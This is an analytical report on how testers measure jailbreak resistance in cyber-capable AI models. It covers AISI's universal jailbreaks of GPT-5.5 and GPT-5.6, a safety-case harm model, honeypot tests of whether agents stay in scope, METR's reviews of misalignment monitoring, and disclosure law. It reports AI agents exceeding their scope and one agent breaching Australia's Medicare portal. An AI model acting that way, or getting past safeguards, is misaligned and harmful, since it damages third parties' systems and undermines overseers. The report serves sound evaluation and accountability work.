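The most common measure is the time a skilled person needs to find a working jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. But the institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

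Testers also measure how widely a jailbreak works. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because serious hacking with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would make slow progress, while a universal jailbreak removes most of that work. A jailbreak can make a model worse at its task, so testers run the jailbroken model on a hacking benchmark to see how well it can still hack.

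A jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on how quickly the developer detects and blocks it. One that takes 100 hours to find and works for an afternoon is probably less useful than one that takes 10 hours to find and works for three months.

Refusal rates are easier to compare but can make a model look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI measured refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, an attacker with five independent attempts would have a 36% chance of at least one success against Astra (1 − 0.915^5) and a 93% chance against Sol. With 20 attempts, the chance against Astra would rise to 83%. For this reason, OpenAI ran a second test in which attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

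### What testers have found

AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks in which an agent takes many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI put much more effort into GPT-5.6, including an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing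 to find similar ones.

AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the written reasoning of the model that judges suspicious conversations, and it saw at once how the filters had classified each attempt. An ordinary attacker lacks this information and would probably need longer. Still, the contrast between OpenAI's 80 chip-years of testing and AISI's few hours shows that the amount of compute a developer uses for testing is a poor guide to the effort an attacker needs.

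| Model | Tester | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Universal cyber jailbreak after six hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations | OpenAI says it mitigated all findings before launch | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated search | New jailbreaks that gave help with exploits, since mitigated | OpenAI |
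| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI |

Astra's results are clearly better. Cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported for earlier models produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. However, the private testers' result is hard to compare with the earlier ones. For Astra, a jailbreak counted only if it got past OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI then used ExploitBench to judge how much skill the model kept. For GPT-5.6, the first check was whether a jailbreak produced prohibited output on several examples. The safeguards section of Astra's system card also reports no jailbreak test by CAISI or by AISI, which had been the most successful outside tester of GPT-5.6.

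OpenAI does not state how many hours the private testers spent on Astra, and finding no jailbreaks means little without that number. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to runs. Testers who found none in 600 hours could be 95% confident that a jailbreak takes at least 200 hours on average, but after only 60 hours that minimum would be 20 hours.

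These results also can't be applied to Anthropic's or Google's models, which have different safeguards. The British institute and CAISI's predecessor tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cited their work as a sign that models were then highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. More recently, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported that one of its writers had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. None of this work measures the current cyber safeguards on Claude Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon.

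Bug bounties can continue the search for jailbreaks after launch by paying anyone who reports one that works. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency and AISI supported public programmes for reporting such failures. They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that developers need good basic security first. A bounty that attracts no reports is weak evidence of safety unless the reward is large enough to interest skilled people.

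### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

A developer that knows a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find still has to decide whether that is long enough. Clymer and colleagues offer a way to decide this as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. In their example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its model adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm, called *T*.

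Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Paid testers then try to get useful answers to these requests with the safeguards on, and they can take the requests in any order and word them however they like. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and records how long it took to get. The results are plotted as a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent.

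Banning testers would interrupt their work too often, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open another account.

The developer combines these curves with estimates of how long attackers are willing to keep trying. In simplified notation, the expected annual harm is

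*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* the damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how the time that attackers invest varies. The harm the model adds is *R* with the safeguarded model available, minus *R* with no model.

Safeguards affect the estimated harm by changing *p*(*t*). Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted model can make *Q* useful requests per day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, the attacker needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success. *E*(*r*) comes from the testers' results. In this calculation, safeguards reduce harm because some attackers give up during the extra time.

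Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million in damage. Each needs 100 useful answers and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unrestricted model. The safeguards add 40 days. Without any model, the work would take 120 days. Attackers have a 10% chance of success if they finish the work and none if they give up early.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Successes per year | Expected annual damage | Damage added by the model |
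|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 2% | 0.04 | $4 million | None |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 1.00 | $100 million | $96 million |
| Model with safeguards | 60 | 10% | 0.20 | $20 million | $16 million |
| Safeguards after a universal jailbreak spreads | 21 | 49% | 0.98 | $98 million | $94 million |

If *T* were $20 million a year, the developer could release the model with its safeguards. But one universal jailbreak that cut the extra time from 40 days to one would bring back nearly all the risk. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, and they want the developer to correct the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. In their simulation, a month was fast enough because the risk didn't exceed the threshold until three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, as attackers still had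 to do the rest of the work.

### The assumption that carries the most weight

For cybersecurity, the argument depends most on attackers needing a long time. The example counts only attempts that take more than two weeks, and it relies on the developer's response to contain the damage when the safeguards fail. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest such failures are likely.

Some cyberattacks move much faster. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours with the safeguards off. If a universal jailbreak gave an attacker comparable help, a repair after one month would come too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply when a few requests can cause great harm, and they leave the question of fast-moving threats open. A version of their method for cyberattacks would need detection and blocking within hours.

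Another important assumption is that the testers are at least as good as the attackers. The developer in the example hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them large sums for success and gives them no shares in the company. It also gives them at least the resources and information an attacker would have. The assumption is reasonable for the attackers in the example, who are novices with less than $30,000. It is much harder to guarantee for a state-sponsored group like the one that used Claude in 2025. OpenAI's account of the threat from GPT-5.6 includes mid-tier nation states and cybercrime groups.

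A cyberattack can also take many routes, so a set of test requests can easily miss one. The developer could test a task that is especially close to harmless work. A jailbreak that fails there might also fail on more obvious attacks, but someone would still have to show this.

The final dollar figure is not very reliable because so many of the inputs are uncertain. The method is still useful because people can use it to identify which input they disagree about. For example, a critic who thinks the developer underestimates attackers' patience can change *f*(*t*) and check whether the conclusion still holds.

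### What changes for approved users

Testers learn much less from trying to jailbreak a model for approved users, because it already answers many requests that would otherwise require a jailbreak. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of OpenAI's sensitive test requests without one. For those requests, *E*(*r*) is close to zero once an attacker has an account, so most of the effort of getting past the safeguards goes into obtaining approval or stealing an approved account.

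An attacker has to get approved only once. Suppose, in the invented example, that getting approved under false pretences takes 45 days. The first attack then takes 65 days, slightly longer than it would against the public safeguards. Each later attack takes only 20 days, until the developer closes the account. Testers therefore need to find out how quickly account reviewers detect misuse, as well as how many dishonest applicants the vetting stops.

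The team that tests identity checks in the safety case could be adapted for this. With the developer's permission, testers could apply under invented company names, or use an approved account as if they had stolen it, and record how long it took the developer to stop them. They couldn't lawfully try everything a criminal would, so experts would have to estimate the rest. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts and work outside an approved scope among the threats from Astra, but its published jailbreak results do not measure either.

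Ordinary jailbreak tests remain useful for Daybreak Blue, where Astra still refuses most of OpenAI's advanced requests, and for uses that stay blocked at every tier, such as malicious or unauthorised attacks. To test the block on unauthorised attacks, testers have to lie about who gave permission and see whether anyone checks the claim.

### Who pays the testers and what they can see

The private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 and Astra have worked with OpenAI over several launches. That experience probably makes them better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards, but a tester who hopes to be hired again may hesitate to embarrass the company. OpenAI does not name the organisations or disclose how it pays them. If payment depends partly on finding jailbreaks, as in the safety case, the testers have good reason to try hard.

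The British government funds AISI, so AISI doesn't need OpenAI's fees. It does need OpenAI's cooperation, since it describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. Research on how testers should get access can also have ties to AI companies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British think tank the Royal United Services Institute, drew on 39 experts and had support from Google. The paper discloses this support and states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

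Time and access also limit what testers can find. Private testers of GPT-5.6 started on 3 June 2026 and worked for more than a month, while OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response. This is a good way to improve the safeguards, but the early results don't describe the final version. Testers have to examine that version again to know whether the changes worked, and AISI was unable to do this for GPT-5.5.

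Developers have good reason to keep some results private, since a detailed report could help attackers. But readers need to know whether the missing details would have changed the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, handles this well. It states that, except where noted, none of the companies' additional redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

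### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews mostly concern what a model might do by itself or how it might speed up research, so they don't test whether users can jailbreak Mythos. They still show what an outsider can learn from a developer's private evidence.

In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR used non-public material from Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how far Anthropic's response altered METR's judgement. It also promised another update if the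 final changes affected its opinion.

METR's review of 20 October 2026 considered Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

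Some of the evidence behind that judgement was not public. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that relies on limited capability also stops working as models improve. On misuse, Clymer and colleagues similarly argue that once tests show an unrestricted model could give attackers meaningful help, the developer can no longer claim that the model is unable to cause the harm and has to show that the safeguards prevent it. OpenAI is already in that position with Astra.

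## Judging a launch from its published documents

Most people who have to decide whether to trust a security model will never be able to test it. A hospital's security manager or a legislator has only the launch announcement, the system card and the press coverage, which mostly contain what the developer chose to disclose. A careful reader can still learn a lot from these documents by considering each claim separately.

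### A procedure in five steps

1. List the claims, and split any sentence that makes more than one. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Cyber describes a model that finds and validates flaws while staying within a researcher's scope. Ability and obedience need different evidence, so these are separate claims.

2. Name the evidence for each claim, and check whether anyone else could confirm it. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that the model had found flaws in Chrome, a popular mobile operating system and a widely used database. Google fixed the Chrome problem under a public catalogue number, which any reader can look up. OpenAI did not name the database, so readers have only its word for that flaw.

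3. Note who produced the evidence and under what conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a score of 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. It also discloses that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems, and that web flaws matter less than flaws in operating systems. Those conditions tell a reader how far to trust the 90%.

4. Look for what is missing, especially anything that could change the conclusion. Common gaps are the number of attempts behind a percentage, the false alarms that accompany a catch rate, a description of the failures and results from real customers.

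5. Rate the claim. It is supported if the evidence fits the claim as worded and someone other than the developer produced it or can check it. It is partly supported if the evidence fits only a narrower claim or comes only from the developer. It is unsupported if the developer has described or asserted something without showing that it works. An unsupported claim may still be true.

Developers sometimes report how much testing they did instead of what it found, as OpenAI did with its 700,000 GPU hours of jailbreak searches for GPT-5.6. Conclusions can also go out of date. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes the model as better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. That may not be true of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to write exploits and released four months later.

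### The GPT-6 Cyber launch, claim by claim

OpenAI officials briefed reporters the day before the launch, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they said about safeguards. The table rates OpenAI's main claims on the evidence in that briefing and the launch coverage. The system card is more detailed, so it is worth searching for the items in the third column, any of which could raise a rating.

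| Claim | Evidence, and who produced it | What is missing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has Critical cyber capability | OpenAI's tests; Irregular found it broadly comparable to GPT-6 Astra | Unaided success against many hardened systems | Partly supported |
| It beats Astra on most cyber tasks | OpenAI's tests; Irregular saw a clear lead only on long tasks | The tasks OpenAI counted | Partly supported |
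| Only a select group gets it at first | OpenAI's access rules, which applicants can check | The number of customers and how OpenAI chose them | Supported |
| It stays within scope | OpenAI's honeypot test | The number of runs, a description of the violations and figures from real use | Partly supported |
| New safeguards detect and limit misuse | A description by OpenAI officials | Catch rates, false alarms and response times | Unsupported |
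| Outsiders have tested the model | Irregular's capability tests | Any outside result on the safeguards | Partly supported |
| It found 81 new, serious Firefox flaws | OpenAI's count; Mozilla rated the flaws high severity | How much the researchers helped | Supported |
| Owners have patched every flaw in the preview | CyberScoop reports that they have; Riley reports fixes for "many" of the Firefox flaws | A count of the fixes | Partly supported |
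| Users can still keep Daybreak work out of model training | A statement by OpenAI's safety lead | Written terms that match the statement | Partly supported |

Firefox and the Linux kernel are good targets for testing the Critical rating because, as Shao notes, developers and security researchers have inspected and hardened both for years. But the threshold requires a model to work without human help, and it is unclear from the coverage how much OpenAI's researchers contributed. The Linux exploits also start from an ordinary user's access to the machine, so an attacker would first have to gain that access. Riley reports that neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

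OpenAI's count of 948 Linux vulnerabilities includes known flaws as well as new discoveries. Shao reports that 588 were previously unknown, so the model wrote exploits for 360 flaws that people already knew about. The total is more than five times the number in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison shows how much the model improved only if the researchers spent similar time and money on both studies, which is not clear from the coverage.

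If the Critical rating is too high, the main result is extra caution, so customers lose little by accepting it. But OpenAI does have a commercial motive to make the model sound powerful. Shao describes security as an important part of the company's plan to sell more to businesses, and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. That motive is a better reason to doubt the claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra than to doubt the rating. On Irregular's set of real products, GPT-6 Cyber solved slightly fewer challenges than Astra.

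The access limit has the best support in the table, but it is temporary. At launch, OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. A month later, those customers still needed separate approval to use it. Readers should therefore record the date of any claim about access.

Readers should also check which model a document describes. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation explains that customers can request a model through an alias, a fixed name that OpenAI can point at a newer model. It listed GPT-5.6-Cyber as the default. If OpenAI changes the default to GPT-6 Cyber, a customer's software could start using a model with a higher risk rating without any change to its code.

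### Scope, monitoring and outside testing

The honeypot result needs more careful reading than any other number in the launch. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's training had included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. The honeypot is based on the same incident, so the model had been trained on something close to the test, and its low violation rate is mainly evidence of how it behaves in similar scenarios.

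The launch coverage gives the violation rate but does not describe the runs in which GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits. The rate counts every violation equally, but a model that logs in to a neighbouring server, notices the mistake and stops is much less dangerous than one that steals passwords and moves on to other machines. Customers would also want to know whether the model reported what it had done. OpenAI could publish these details without revealing how to provoke a violation.

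The coverage also gives no figures from real use. This is understandable for GPT-6 Cyber itself, which few customers had used before launch, but approved users had been working with GPT-5.6-Cyber for 87 days. OpenAI could have reported how many of their sessions it reviewed and how often the model attacked something outside its scope. Even an imperfect count would have helped readers judge how closely the honeypot resembles a customer's network.

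OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, had a section on the honeypot test ten days before the GPT-6 Cyber launch. Using the same test for several models makes them easier to compare. It also gives OpenAI more chances to train its models for that test. A later model's perfect score would therefore mean less than an early one's unless OpenAI changed the scenarios.

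The claim about misuse monitoring is supported only by descriptions. Officials told CyberScoop that OpenAI had added identity and account requirements, monitoring for rule-breaking by the model, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a user requests high-risk work. CyberScoop does not report whether a person or another program handles a check-in, or whether the model waits for an answer. A human reviewer could slow an urgent test, while an automated one might miss the same misuse as the existing filters. A testing firm could also learn from these details how much of its client's information leaves its network.

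A dispute over data shows why written terms matter. In the week before the launch, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue that it would use sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", including to strengthen safeguards against misuse, even if users had opted out of sharing. Security researchers worried that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, then told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. His explanation is reassuring, but the notice allows broader use. Until the written terms match what he said, researchers with confidential work have good reason to be careful.

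Irregular's involvement provides outside evidence only about capability. Irregular described its earlier study of Astra as work with OpenAI on offensive security tests. The launch coverage of GPT-6 Cyber reports no outside attempt to defeat the model's safeguards, though a reader who sees an independent laboratory named in a system card could easily assume that the laboratory had made one.

Which rating matters most depends on the reader. A company that plans to run GPT-6 Cyber on its own network should care most about scope, and can make up for the partial evidence on it by restricting what the model can reach. A legislator worried about criminals should care most about misuse monitoring, but the launch coverage contains almost no evidence about it.

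### What later records add

A system card can change after readers have relied on it. When OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September 2026, it said more about the limits of its alignment tests and clarified how the honeypot related to the model's training. The added context makes a clean honeypot score less impressive, and anyone who judged the model in its first six days did not have it. OpenAI deserves credit for recording the change in a public log. Readers should note the date of the version they used and check the log before relying on the card again.

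Later accounts of incidents can matter even more. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a further post, dated 26 August, about the Hugging Face break-in, five weeks after the company first disclosed its part in it. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. Someone who read the GPT-5.6 card in July would probably have known about few of these cases.

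OpenAI reported 19 cases of agents misbehaving but did not publish how many tasks its agents had carried out, so readers cannot work out how often agents misbehave. A company may also report more cases because it searched its records more thoroughly. The descriptions of the cases are more useful than the total because they show what kinds of failure happen outside tests, and readers can check whether the next system card includes tests for them.

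In one of the most serious cases, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) in the Australian technology publication Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

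The delay would have been a problem even if the agent had taken nothing. The owner of a breached system needs to find the flaw, change any exposed passwords and check whether anyone else got in the same way. Australian officials could not act on the breach for about three months because nobody had told them about it. No launch document could have revealed the breach, so a reader should also check how quickly a developer has told victims about past incidents.

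### What the law makes developers disclose

The law now requires some of these disclosures. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026 for the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Rules | Status | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
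| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Starts on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework and reports similar to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; the AI Act duties behind it have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | A full report on each model covered; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

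SB 53 requires a large developer's report to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. It does not require the developer to publish a false-alarm rate, a description of failed tests or the number of runs behind a percentage. A developer could comply with the law and still leave most of the gaps in the GPT-6 Cyber table.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably met none of these conditions, because its direct effects were minor. Even if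 it had met one, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell California's emergency services office, not the Australian government.

Starting in 2027, California will publish incident reports only as anonymised totals. The EU code sends the most detailed material to regulators, who can ask questions about it that the public can't. A customer comparing two models still depends mainly on what the developers choose to publish.

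SB 53 also helps outsiders by requiring a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes and barring it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it has done so. Following the framework was once voluntary, but California's attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer still writes the framework, however, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

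### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required.

The Midas Project compared two public documents, OpenAI's framework and the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the framework, a model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. In the system card, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and wrote that doing so meant "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project argued that the safeguards against misalignment were missing.

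OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law.

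The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the framework attaches the requirement to the High rating and a reader would not expect an extra condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still somewhat reasonable, because a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to cause serious harm by itself.

OpenAI was more cautious about the model's cybersecurity ability than about its autonomy. It acknowledged in the card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, and it called strong results on its three warning tests "necessary but not sufficient" for that rating. It applied the rating anyway because the model had passed all three tests, which covered hacking exercises, web flaws and simulated networks, so it could not rule out High capability. OpenAI was right to be cautious there, but for autonomy it relied on indirect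 evidence to decide that a safeguard was unnecessary. A consistently cautious approach would have required the safeguard until better tests were available.

The case shows that outsiders can catch a mismatch between a policy and a launch if the developer publishes enough detail about both. But they couldn't check what protections existed inside OpenAI's systems, and they couldn't bring the state's case themselves. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. If regulators never explain publicly how they interpret the framework, OpenAI and its critics can keep disagreeing about what the framework promised.

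A developer can respond to such a complaint by rewriting the unclear passage, but this helps readers only if the new wording is at least as protective as the old. Anyone assessing a later launch should compare the version of the framework in force on the launch date with the one before it.

### How much should stay secret

Developers have strong reasons to keep some information about safeguards private. An attacker who could see as much of OpenAI's filters as AISI's testers did would probably find jailbreaks much faster. Details of unpatched flaws are even more dangerous, since an attacker could use them at once. Incident reports can also expose a victim's network before the victim has repaired it.

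Security engineers have long held that a good encryption system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Its designers can then publish the method and let others look for mistakes. AI filters do not yet meet this standard. They work statistically and have no equivalent of a key, so publishing exactly how they work would help people get past them. The principle is still a useful warning against relying on secrecy, because attackers can learn a lot about a filter by sending it requests.

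Secrecy also protects weak safeguards from criticism, as METR's review of Anthropic's unpublished evidence on monitoring suggests. Customers who overestimate a safeguard may leave out their own protections. Third parties such as Hugging Face and Medicare never agreed to rely on OpenAI's safeguards, and they need to know what happened more than customers do.

The best compromise is to publish results and keep methods private. Neither the number of honeypot runs nor a short account of what GPT-6 Cyber did when it left its scope would help anyone make it leave. The case for publishing catch rates is less clear, because attackers could use them to learn which kinds of misuse a filter handles badly. But OpenAI has already published catch rates for GPT-5.6, so it evidently considered that risk acceptable.

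Time limits could settle some of the harder cases. Developers could publish the details of a jailbreak a fixed time after blocking it, much as security researchers do with software flaws. SB 53 offers a partial model for material that has to stay private longer. It lets developers redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, justify the removal and keep the unredacted version for five years. An outside reviewer with access to that version could tell the public whether the missing material would change the conclusion.
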